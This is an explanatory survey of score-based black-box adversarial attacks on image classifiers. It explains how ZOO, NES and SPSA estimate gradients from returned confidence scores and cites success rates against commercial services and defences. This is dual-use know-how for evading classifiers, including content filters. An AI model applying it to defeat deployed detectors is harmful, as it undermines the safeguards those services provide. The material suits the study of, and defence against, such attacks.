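# Score-based black-box attacks: estimating gradients from a classifier's confidence scores

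## What does a classifier reveal when it reports its confidence?

A score-based black-box attack uses the confidence scores that a machine-learning classifier returns to make it err, without access to the model's internals. A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by what they show or files into harmless and malicious. Many companies run classifiers as online services and keep the models' internals private, so a customer can only send an input and read the output. The output often includes a score for each class, which is a number expressing how confident the classifier is that the input belongs there. An attacker can send many slightly different versions of one image, track how the score changes, and work out which small changes lead towards a mistake. Combined, these changes can produce an image that the classifier gets wrong but that a person would hardly tell from the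 original. Most of the research deals with image classifiers.

### From pixels to scores

To a neural network an image is a long list of numbers. Inception-v3, an image classifier that many of the experiments use as their target, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 268,203 numbers. The network puts these through layer after layer of arithmetic. Its weights, the numbers that training has settled, govern that arithmetic, and at the end stands one raw number per class, the logit. Logits can be large or small, positive or negative. To turn them into scores, most networks apply the softmax function, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, write as

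$$F_k(x) = \frac{e^{Z_k(x)}}{\sum_i e^{Z_i(x)}}$$

where $Z_k(x)$ is the logit for class $k$ on input $x$ and $F_k(x)$ is the score. The exponential makes every score positive and the division makes them sum to one. The label is simply the class with the highest score.

Suppose a network classifies photographs as cat, fox or dog, and for one photograph it computes the logits 4.0, 1.2 and 0.4. Softmax converts these to scores of 0.919, 0.056 and 0.025, and the label is "cat". The difference between the logarithms of two scores equals the difference between their logits, so anyone who receives all the scores can recover the logits, up to a constant added to all of them.

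Commercial services often return scores that do not form a probability distribution. Google Cloud documents an image-labelling service that returns ten labels by default, each with a score between 0 and 1. Its sample response for a street scene begins with "Street" at 0.87294734, "Snapshot" at 0.8523099 and "Town" at 0.8481104. These scores add up to more than 1 because several labels can apply to the same image. The AWS reference page for *DetectLabels*, a similar service, gives an example with a lighthouse at 98.4629 out of 100, a rock at 79.2097 and the sea at 75.061. An attacker can use these scores too, since the attack only requires a number that changes when the image does.

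### What counts as fooling the classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers define "slightly" with a perturbation bound, usually written $\epsilon$, because without a limit anyone could change the classifier's answer by swapping in a different picture. They allow only altered images $x'$ for which $\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original image and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change.

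Two norms are the most common. The maximum-change norm, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single number in the image. The Euclidean norm, written $\ell_2$, is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same attacks differently. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts all 268,203 of them by 0.05, the maximum change is 0.05 while the Euclidean distance is about 26. If the attacker instead flips one value from 0 to 1, both norms give 1. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used a maximum change of 0.05. Neither norm models human eyesight very well, and Chen and colleagues call the choice of the best measure an open question, but using a conventional norm makes attacks comparable.

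An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the wrong class the attacker chose, such as "yield sign" for an image of a stop sign. This makes the targeted attack strictly harder.

It helps to have a single number for how close an untargeted attack is to success. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, give the usual one, the margin loss:

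$$L(x, y) = f_y(x) - \max_{t \neq y} f_t(x)$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $f_t(x)$ is the score for class $t$, so the margin loss is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. For the cat photograph it is 0.919 − 0.056 = 0.863. When it falls below zero, another class scores higher than the correct one and the attack has succeeded. The correct class's score alone would be a worse guide, because an image that scores 0.40 for cat is still classified correctly if no other class scores above 0.35, while one that scores 0.49 for cat is misclassified if it scores 0.51 for fox.

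Chen and colleagues instead subtract the logarithms of the scores, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly the whole total, and the plain difference then barely changes. Taking logarithms doesn't affect the sign of the difference. For a targeted attack, they subtract the target class's log score from the highest log score among the other classes, so the attack succeeds only when the target class scores highest.

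### How an attacker with the weights proceeds

The gradient of the margin loss is a list of slopes, one for each number in the image. Each slope is the rate at which the margin would change if that number rose slightly and the others stayed the same. An attacker who has the weights can compute all the slopes at once by backpropagation, which is also used to train networks and works backwards through the layers from output to input.

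Slopes this small can still have a large effect together because there are so many of them. For a small change to the image, the margin moves by roughly the sum of each slope times the change to its pixel value. Under a maximum-change bound, the attacker may move every value by up to $\epsilon$, so the best choice is to move each one the full distance in whichever direction lowers the margin. If the slopes average 0.0001 in size, moving one value by 0.05 lowers the margin by only 0.000005. Moving all 268,203 lowers it by about 1.3, and a margin between probabilities can never be larger than 1. The straight-line approximation will break down somewhere along the way, but the calculation shows why a change too faint to see can flip a label.

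An attack that takes this one big step is quick and fairly crude. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for many small steps instead, a method known as projected gradient descent. In terms of the margin loss, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x^t)\big)\right)$$

and the whole procedure runs as follows.

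1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the perturbation bound.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$, down where its slope is positive and up where it is negative.
4. Project back into the permitted region (the $\Pi$ in the formula). With the maximum-change norm this means clipping: any value that has drifted more than $\epsilon$ from where it began goes back to the limit.
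5. Repeat until the margin drops below zero or the steps run out.

Mądry and colleagues write the step with a plus sign, because they climb the training loss, which grows as the correct class's score shrinks.

Mądry and colleagues also tested how reliably an attacker can raise a classifier's loss by following its gradient. On two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs, they started the procedure from many random points around the same original. The loss rose fairly steadily and levelled off after a few steps. Over 100,000 restarts, the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, even though the final images lay far apart. So there are many adversarial examples around a given image, most of them about equally good, and an attacker who follows the gradient at all competently will find one. From this, the researchers conjectured that no attack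 relying on gradients alone would do much better.

The more useful detail for an outsider is that step 3 keeps the sign of each slope but discards its size. Chen and colleagues concluded from this that an attack can often succeed with only a rough estimate of the gradient.

### What remains without the weights

An attacker without the model's weights cannot use backpropagation and can only send queries, each an input for which the service returns an answer. Much then depends on what that answer contains. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues described three cases, using services of the time as examples. Clarifai's detector of indecent images returned a score for each of its two classes. Google's Cloud Vision service returned scores for only the top few classes. Google Photos tagged users' pictures with labels but gave no scores. Chen and colleagues also describe a more restrictive case, which they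 call "no-box", where the attacker cannot query the target at all.

In the cat example, the attacker brightens a small patch of the photograph and submits it again. The cat's logit falls from 4.0 to 3.8 while the others stay the same, so the scores become 0.903, 0.067 and 0.030. The cat's score has dropped from about 0.92 to 0.90 and the margin from 0.863 to 0.836, but the label is still "cat". An attacker who sees the scores learns that brightening this patch helps. If the margin had risen, the attacker would have tried darkening the patch instead. An attacker who sees only the label learns nothing from small changes until one of them crosses the boundary between two classes.

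A classifier's confidence score changes gradually with the input, so an attacker can test small changes to find which direction lowers it. The predicted label stays the same until the input crosses a decision boundary, so its gradient is zero away from the boundary. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) states that when only the predicted label is available, neither gradient-based nor score-based methods work.

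Attackers who see only labels need a different kind of method. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and gradually move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. This works, but according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), label-only attacks need thousands of queries where the strongest score-based attacks can succeed with dozens.

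An untargeted attacker needs only two scores, the correct class's and the runner-up's, because the margin loss uses no others. A service that returns only the top five of 1,000 classes therefore withholds very little from this attacker. It withholds more from a targeted attacker, whose chosen class may rank far below the top five. Amazon's service omits labels with a confidence under 55 by default, which could hide the runner-up, but the caller can lower that threshold with a request parameter.

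The Google and Amazon pages for the image-labelling services they sell to developers show confidence scores to four decimal places or more as an ordinary part of the answer. Brendel and colleagues wrote in 2017 that real applications rarely expose such scores, and gave this as a reason to study label-only attacks. Their claim is fair for a self-driving car or a photo album, but it seems too strong for these labelling services.

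### Where the idea came from

The first practical attacks on remote classifiers used only the labels they returned, not scores. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) collected a small set of inputs, asked the target to label them, and trained a substitute network on the answers. They then used the substitute to pick new inputs in the directions where its output was changing, had the target label those as well, and trained again. Since they had the substitute's weights, they could build adversarial examples against it with standard methods and try these on the target. A network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of them. The figures for models hosted by Amazon and Google were 96.19% and 88.94%.

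This is a transfer attack, in which the attacker crafts an adversarial example on one model and relies on it to fool another. It often does, because models trained on the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. But the attacker follows the substitute's gradients, which may differ from the target's. Ilyas and colleagues note that such examples do not always transfer, especially in targeted attacks. Chen and colleagues found that the substitute method succeeded only against small networks for handwritten digits and hardly scaled to ImageNet, the large photograph collection that is the field's standard test.

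The alternative was to query the target itself. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, altered a few pixels at a time, measured how far the correct class's score fell, and concentrated on the pixels that lowered it most. On ImageNet they changed about 0.5% of the pixels per image on average. They described the procedure as computing "an implicit approximation to the gradient", which is very close to the later idea of estimating the gradient from scores. The timeline in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) places their work eleven months before ZOO, which is usually credited as the first attack of this kind. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, calls ZOO only "one of the first" accepted works to rely on queries.

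In November 2017, ZOO made the approximation explicit. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means finding the low point of a function from its values alone, without a formula for its slope. Chen and colleagues nudged a pixel value up and down, compared the scores, and used the difference to estimate the target's own slope at that pixel. They could then run an attack designed for people who have the weights, and they chose one of the strongest, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. They didn't have to train a substitute model, so the attack lost no effectiveness in transferring from one to the target. Their version did about as well as the original attack, though it took longer.

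The vocabulary has hardly changed since. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) still separates transfer attacks from attacks that query the target, and divides the latter into score-based and label-only (or "decision-based") attacks. The distinction between transfer and query attacks is not strict, because Papernot and colleagues also queried their target, though they did so to train a substitute, whereas a score-based attacker queries to learn which direction to change one particular image.

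## How can an attacker estimate a gradient from scores alone?

An attacker who receives scores can estimate one entry of the gradient by changing one pixel value slightly and dividing the change in the score by the change in the value. These attacks differ mainly in which changes they try and how they combine the resulting scores.

A classifier with three inputs is small enough to check the methods by hand. Suppose it computes the logit $z = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$ and reports the score $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for one class, leaving $1-s$ for the other. This is a logistic classifier, equivalent to softmax with two classes. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), the logit is 1.0 and the score is 0.731. The score changes with the logit at the rate $s(1-s) = 0.197$, so the score's gradient is 0.197 times the weights (2, −1, 0.5), or (0.393, −0.197, 0.098). The attacker knows only the input and the score, not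 the weights or the gradient, and wants to lower the score below 0.5, where the other class wins.

### One coordinate at a time

Let $L(x)$ be the number the attacker tracks, whether a raw score or a loss built from scores. Let $e_i$ be the list with a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so that $x + he_i$ is the input with its $i$-th value raised by $h$. A Taylor expansion writes the new value in terms of the derivatives at the old point:

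$$L(x + he_i) = L(x) + hL'_i + \frac{h^2}{2}L''_i + \frac{h^3}{6}L'''_i + \dots$$

Here $L'_i$ is the slope the attacker wants, $L''_i$ is the curvature along the same coordinate and $L'''_i$ is the rate at which the curvature changes. Subtracting $L(x)$ and dividing by $h$ gives the forward difference:

$$\frac{L(x + he_i) - L(x)}{h} = L'_i + \frac{h}{2}L''_i + \dots$$

Its error comes mostly from the curvature and shrinks in proportion to $h$. A second probe on the other side of the point does better. Replacing $h$ by $-h$ in the expansion flips the sign of the odd terms and leaves the even ones alone. When the attacker subtracts one expansion from the other, the curvature terms therefore cancel, and what remains is the central difference:

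$$\frac{L(x + he_i) - L(x - he_i)}{2h} = L'_i + \frac{h^2}{6}L'''_i + \dots$$

The error of the central difference shrinks with the square of the step, so halving $h$ quarters it instead of only halving it, as with the forward difference. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) proves error bounds of the same two forms for whole gradients. The bounds also contain a term that grows as the step shrinks, because dividing by a small number magnifies any noise or rounding in the score.

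For the logistic classifier, a step of 0.1 gives these results:

| Coordinate | Score after raising it | Score after lowering it | Central difference | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76852 | 0.68997 | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| 2 | 0.71095 | 0.75026 | −0.197 | −0.197 |
| 3 | 0.74077 | 0.72112 | 0.098 | 0.098 |

Six queries recover the gradient to three decimal places. The forward difference gives 0.375 for the first coordinate, which is off by 0.019, while the central difference is off by 0.0005. With a step of 0.01, the forward difference's error falls tenfold to 0.0018 and the central difference's error falls a hundredfold to 0.000005.

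### ZOO and the logarithm of the score

ZOO applies the central difference to image classifiers. Chen and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and used a step of 0.0001 throughout. For an untargeted attack, the number they tracked was

$$L(x) = \max\left\{\log F_y(x) - \max_{t \neq y} \log F_t(x),\; -\kappa\right\}$$

where $F_y$ is the correct class's score and $\kappa$ sets a floor, which they put at zero in these experiments. This is the margin loss computed on log scores, except that it stops falling once another class has caught up. The attack minimises the squared Euclidean distance from the original image plus a constant times this loss. Before the label flips, the loss pulls the image towards a mistake. Afterwards only the distance is left to reduce, so the attack works on making the change smaller. ZOO thus has no fixed perturbation bound and looks for the smallest change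 it can find.

The logarithm matters when the classifier's confidence is very high. Suppose a two-class network's logits differ by 12, so the leading class scores 0.999994. If a change to the image narrows the gap between the logits to 11, that score falls only to 0.999983. The difference between the two classes' scores changes by about 0.00002, and a probe that changes a single pixel value by 0.0001 would change it far less. The difference between the log scores, however, falls from 12 to 11. Chen and colleagues call the logarithm essential to their attack for this reason. It also makes the attack similar to Carlini and Wagner's, which requires access to the weights and uses a loss built from the logits.

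In the logistic example, the logarithm of $s/(1-s)$ is the logit, which is a linear function of the input. Because it has no curvature, even a forward difference with a large step is exact. An attacker who takes this logarithm measures slopes of 2, −1 and 0.5, which are the weights.

A real image has far more coordinates. An Inception-v3 input has 268,203, and central differences take two queries for each, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. Even for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, one gradient takes 24,576 queries. An attack may take hundreds of steps, each with a new gradient.

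Chen and colleagues therefore never computed a full gradient. In each iteration, their program picked 128 pixel values at random, estimated the slope for each from two queries, and moved those 128 values while leaving the rest of the image alone. Optimisation theory calls this stochastic coordinate descent. To decide how far to move each value, they used Adam, an update rule common in training networks, which keeps running averages of each coordinate's past slopes and of their squares. They also tried Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature. The curvature comes almost free, from the two scores already in hand and the score of the unaltered current image:

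$$L''_i \approx \frac{L(x + he_i) - 2L(x) + L(x - he_i)}{h^2}$$

All 128 coordinates share the middle term, so Newton's method needs only one more query per iteration. Adam was still faster in most of the tests and usually found smaller changes.

They tested ZOO on three image datasets. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. For each of these two datasets, they ran untargeted attacks on 200 images and 900 targeted attacks, trying all nine wrong classes for each of 100 images. They also ran untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 using 150 photographs from ImageNet. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. Its last column gives the better result of two transfer attacks from a substitute network.

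| Images and aim | Carlini and Wagner's attack, with the weights | ZOO with Adam | Best attack through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 40.6% |
| MNIST, targeted | 100% | 98.9% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100% | 96.8% | 11.5% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 100% | 88.9% | not run |

With Newton's method instead of Adam, ZOO's success rate for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 was 97.0%, and its other success rates on the small images were unchanged. ZOO's changes to these images were also only slightly larger than those made by the attack that uses the model's weights. For untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance was 0.200 with ZOO and 0.180 with the weights, but an attack took 3.4 minutes with ZOO and 12 seconds with the weights.

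Attacking an ImageNet classifier was harder. The researchers stopped each attack after 1,500 iterations, about 20 minutes, and confined the changes to a coarse 32-by-32 grid to shrink the search. In that time ZOO estimated 192,000 slopes, fewer than the number of pixel values in the photograph. The average change was about three times as large as in an attack that used the classifier's weights, although the researchers judged it still invisible to the eye.

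They tried a targeted attack on Inception-v3 only once, aiming to have a photograph of a bagel classified as a grand piano. The untargeted attack had already failed on this image. The targeted attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, when the network's confidence in "bagel" had dropped from 97% to about 0.6% and its confidence in "grand piano" had risen from 0.0006% to just over 0.6%, enough to rank first. Because they deliberately picked a hard case, this is good evidence that such attacks are possible, but one image is little evidence of how often they would work.

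### All pixels at once

The attacker can also change all the pixel values at once, along a random direction $u$ with one entry per value, and measure the slope along that direction. This slope closely approximates the sum of the individual slopes, each multiplied by the matching entry of $u$. Multiplying the measured slope by $u$ gives a rough estimate of the entire gradient from two queries.

In the logistic example, again with a step of 0.1, the direction (1, 1, −1) gives the probes (0.6, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). Their scores are 0.74077 and 0.72112, so the slope along the direction is 0.098 and the estimated gradient is (0.098, 0.098, −0.098). The true gradient is (0.393, −0.197, 0.098). The estimate's first entry has the right sign but a quarter of the right size, and its other two entries have the wrong sign.

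The error arises because the measured slope mixes all three true slopes: 0.393 − 0.197 − 0.098 = 0.098. The estimate for the first coordinate contains its own slope, 0.393, plus contributions from the second and third that have no business there. Another direction changes the signs of those contributions. There are eight directions with entries of 1 or −1, but opposite directions give the same estimate, which leaves four to try:

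| Direction | Slope along it | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.098 | (0.098, 0.098, −0.098) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0.688 | (0.688, −0.688, 0.688) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0.492 | (0.492, −0.492, −0.492) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.295 | (0.295, 0.295, 0.295) |
| Average | | (0.393, −0.197, 0.098) |

The average of the four is the true gradient. In general, if the entries of $u$ are independent, average zero and have an average square of one, then

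$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla L \cdot u)\,u_i\right] = \sum_j L'_j\,\mathbb{E}[u_j u_i] = L'_i$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over random directions. The product $u_j u_i$ averages zero unless $j$ and $i$ are the same coordinate, so the unwanted contributions cancel in the long run and the right slope stays.

Using random directions to recover the full gradient doesn't save queries. The four directions took eight queries, while the coordinates took six. Berahas and colleagues conclude that random directions need at least as many samples as there are coordinates to match the accuracy of ordinary finite differences, and that they offer no advantage in standard optimisation.

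An attacker can stop much earlier, though. The average of the first two rows is (0.393, −0.295, 0.295), in which every sign is already correct, and a projected-gradient attack under the maximum-change norm uses only the signs. Moving all the values at once also lowers the logit more than moving one value, with the same maximum change and two queries in each case. Measuring a single coordinate of the logistic classifier and moving it by 0.1 in the helpful direction lowers the logit by 0.117 on average over the three coordinates. Measuring one of the four directions and moving along it, changing each value by 0.1, lowers the logit by 0.2 on average.

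### The identity behind natural evolution strategies

Most attacks along random directions draw the entries of $u$ from a Gaussian distribution and derive the estimate differently. Natural evolution strategies (NES) are optimisation methods that scatter random variants around the current point, score each one, and move the point towards those that score well. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used a version of NES to train networks to play Atari games and to make a simulated human figure walk. They varied the network's weights, whereas an attacker varies the pixels.

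NES follows the slope of a blurred version of $L$, which is its average over a Gaussian cloud of points around $x$:

$$L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[L(x + \sigma u)\right] = \int L(v)\,\pi(v \mid x)\,dv$$

The entries of $u$ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, $\sigma$ is the radius of the cloud, and $\pi(v \mid x)$ is the density of the cloud at the point $v$. The attacker can't differentiate $L$, but $x$ appears in the integral only through the density, whose formula the attacker knows.

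1. Move the derivative inside the integral, where it acts on $\pi$ alone: $\nabla L_\sigma(x) = \int L(v)\,\nabla_x \pi(v \mid x)\,dv$.
2. Replace $\nabla_x \pi$ by $\pi\,\nabla_x \log \pi$, which is the same thing by the chain rule. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) calls this the "log-likelihood trick". It turns the integral back into an average over the cloud.
3. The logarithm of the Gaussian density is $-\|v - x\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is $(v - x)/\sigma^2$, and since $v = x + \sigma u$, this equals $u/\sigma$.

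Put together, these steps give

$$\nabla L_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[L(x + \sigma u)\,u\right]$$

The right-hand side contains only values of $L$, which the attacker can get by querying. The identity gives the blurred function's gradient exactly, and that gradient approaches the gradient of $L$ as the radius shrinks. Salimans and colleagues point out that blurring can help, because the average is smooth even where $L$ has jumps.

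The simplest method is to draw random directions, multiply each by the score at its probe, average the results, and divide by the radius $\sigma$. This estimate is correct on average but almost useless in practice because it is so noisy. In the logistic example with a radius of 0.1, the probe along (1, 1, −1) scores 0.741 and contributes (7.41, 7.41, −7.41), although no entry of the true gradient is larger than 0.4. Nearly all of this contribution comes from the unperturbed score of about 0.73, which has nothing to do with the slope. With a radius of 0.001, the entries would be about 731 in size. These errors cancel very slowly as more directions are averaged. Berahas and colleagues note that the variance grows without bound as the radius goes to zero.

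Sending probes in opposite pairs removes the problem. The probe along (−1, −1, 1) scores 0.721 and contributes (−7.21, −7.21, 7.21). Averaged with the first contribution, this leaves (0.10, 0.10, −0.10), the same as the central difference along that direction. The ordinary level of the score cancels within each pair, and so does the curvature, just as it did for a single coordinate. Statisticians call such pairs antithetic. With $m$ pairs the estimate is

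$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{L(x + \sigma u_k) - L(x - \sigma u_k)}{2\sigma}\,u_k$$

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) rewrote NES in this way in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an early version of their 2018 paper, and concluded that it amounts to finite differences along random directions. They added that random Gaussian directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each new pair measures something the earlier pairs mostly missed.

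Instead of using pairs, an attacker can subtract the current image's score from every probe's score. This removes the ordinary level with one extra query, shared among all the directions. The curvature remains, but the same number of queries covers almost twice as many directions. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) gives one example where this forward version does better and another where pairs do, so neither is best for every function.

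### How SPSA differs

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, is an older method from engineering. James Spall, who developed it, described uses such as timing the traffic signals of a whole road network, where testing one signal at a time would have taken years. In Spall (1998), *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, the estimate for coordinate $i$ is

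$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{L(x + h\Delta) - L(x - h\Delta)}{2h\Delta_i}$$

where $\Delta$ is the random direction. The numerator is the same for every coordinate, so two measurements are enough whatever the number of coordinates. SPSA divides by the direction's entry where NES multiplies by it. If the entries are all 1 or −1, dividing and multiplying give the same result, so the four-row table above shows SPSA as well. Gaussian entries would cause trouble, because some of them fall close to zero and dividing by them produces enormous estimates. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, chose entries of 1 and −1 for their SPSA attack for this reason.

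Spall is much more optimistic about random directions than Berahas and colleagues are. He reports that, under fairly general conditions, SPSA reaches the same accuracy as coordinate-by-coordinate differences in the same number of steps, with only a small fraction of the measurements. I think the two positions are compatible because they answer different questions.

Berahas and colleagues study how accurate each gradient estimate is, while Spall studies where a long series of small steps ends up. Over such a series, the errors of separate estimates partly cancel. An adversarial attack is closer to Spall's case because it takes many small steps, and no single step has to be accurate.

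Uesato and colleagues compared the methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, using the ResNet-50 network as the target. Each attack could take up to 300 steps and change pixel values by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The batch size is the number of finite-difference estimates used in each step, and the table shows the share of images that the network still classified correctly after the attack.

| Batch size | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
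|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES perform almost equally well. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) likewise reports that the distribution of the random directions makes little difference. ZOO performs much worse, but Uesato and colleagues ran it without the refinements that Chen and colleagues had added for ImageNet, so the table probably overstates its disadvantage. SPSA is still in use. For its gradient-free attacks, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) averages paired SPSA estimates over several random directions.

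### The whole attack

The rest of the attack is projected gradient descent with the estimate $\hat{g}$ in place of the true gradient. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues ran it against Inception-v3 as a targeted attack with a maximum change of 0.05. Before each step, they drew fresh Gaussian directions and queried the classifier at two points for each, the current image plus and minus 0.001 times the direction. They averaged the results to get $\hat{g}$, took a step of 0.01 along its signs, and clipped as usual. They repeated this until the classifier returned the target class.

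Their update formula subtracts the sign of the gradient, which is right for a loss that falls as the target class's score rises, such as the negative logarithm of that score. An attacker who estimates the gradient of the score itself has to add the sign instead. They used 50 samples per estimate, which their text describes as 25 directions and the 25 opposite directions, although their printed algorithm, taken literally, would send 50 pairs. They tried 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target class, and 99.2% of the attacks succeeded within a million queries.

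The same loop works on the logistic classifier. Suppose the maximum change is 0.3, the step is 0.1, and the attacker probes along (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1) each time, which gives the correct signs. The input moves from (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.1). The score falls from 0.731 to 0.657, 0.574 and 0.488, and the label flips after 12 probes. An attacker who used only the direction (1, 1, −1) would reach the limit of 0.3 with the score still at 0.701.

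The estimate is much less accurate for a real image than in this example, because a few dozen probes must approximate 268,203 slopes. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how much accuracy an attack needs. They took the true gradients of an ImageNet classifier, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the coordinates and gave the rest random signs. About 60% of the signs were then correct, compared with 50% from guessing. A single step of size 0.05 along these signs still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 images.

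An estimate from a few dozen probes agrees with the true gradient less closely than that, so the attack relies on estimates from many steps. The true gradient changes little from one step to the next. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry measured a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between successive gradients, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Each step probes new directions, so the errors differ and tend to cancel over many steps, while the correct part adds up.

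Given enough probes, the attack works almost as well as one that uses the weights. Uesato and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial examples, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. Projected gradient descent with the true gradient cut the network's accuracy to 47%, and SPSA cut it to 51%. For only 0.2% of the images, SPSA succeeded and projected gradient descent failed.

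Estimated gradients can also work where backpropagation fails. One defence that Uesato and colleagues examined applies JPEG compression, which has no usable derivative, to each image before classifying it. Another, PixelDefend, cleans the image through a long optimisation in which the gradient shrinks to almost zero. SPSA needs only the final output, so it avoids both problems. It reduced accuracy to 0% for JPEG compression on ImageNet and to 10% for PixelDefend on CIFAR-10, where the strongest attack in PixelDefend's original evaluation had left 75%.

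Combining the same scores in a cleverer way would improve the estimate only slightly. Each pair of probes gives one equation about the unknown gradient. When there are fewer equations than unknowns, the standard method is least squares, which picks the smallest gradient that fits all the measurements. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that when there are far fewer probes than pixel values, the NES estimate is almost as well aligned with the true gradient as the least-squares estimate. They also showed that least squares is the best estimate for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. To do much better with the same number of queries, an attacker needs some prior knowledge of the gradient.

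## How many queries does an attack need, and what has lowered the number?

An untargeted attack on an undefended image classifier that returns all its scores now takes about a hundred queries on average. In 2017, ZOO needed up to 384,000 for one ImageNet photograph. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because ZOO also searched for the smallest change that would work, but most of the reduction is real. Attackers achieved it by using what they already knew about images and networks, and later by no longer estimating the gradient, with little help from cleverer arithmetic.

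### Why larger images cost more

A pair of probes along a random direction measures the slope along that one line. It gives no information about the directions perpendicular to it. After $k$ random directions, the attacker knows only the part of the gradient that lies in the $k$-dimensional space those directions span. If the image has $d$ pixel values, a random space of that kind captures on average $k/d$ of the gradient's squared length. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

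$$\cos\theta \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

With 50 directions, the cosine is 0.014 for an Inception-v3 input with 268,203 values, an angle of more than 89 degrees. It is 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and 0.25 for an MNIST digit with 784.

The number of directions needed to keep the cosine fixed grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. For a given image, doubling the cosine takes four times as many directions. A cosine of 0.5 for an Inception-v3 input would take about 67,000 directions.

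Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, point to the same dependence in optimisation theory. The error bound for gradient descent with estimated gradients shrinks like $\sqrt{d/T}$ after $T$ steps, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, so an image with ten times as many pixel values needs about ten times as many steps for the same guarantee. The bound covers a broad class of functions, and an attack on a particular classifier may need fewer steps.

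### Why so poor an estimate is enough

When an attacker moves every pixel value by the same amount, each value that moves the wrong way offsets some of the effect of the others. If the attacker knows 20% of the gradient's signs and guesses the rest, the guesses cancel out on average, and the step lowers the margin by about 20% of what perfect signs would achieve. Perfect signs lowered the margin by about 1.3 in the earlier calculation, so this step would lower it by 0.27. That is enough to fool the classifier on many photographs, which fits the test by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, where such a step succeeded on more than 60% of images.

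Their figure may be slightly too high, because they counted misclassified images among 1,000 random ones, and the classifier probably got some of those wrong even before the attack. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) repeated the test on only the 792 photographs that its classifier had got right. When the attack used correct signs for the 30% of coordinates with the largest slopes and random signs for the rest, the classifier misclassified about 70% of the photographs. This choice of coordinates makes the test easier, since large slopes matter most.

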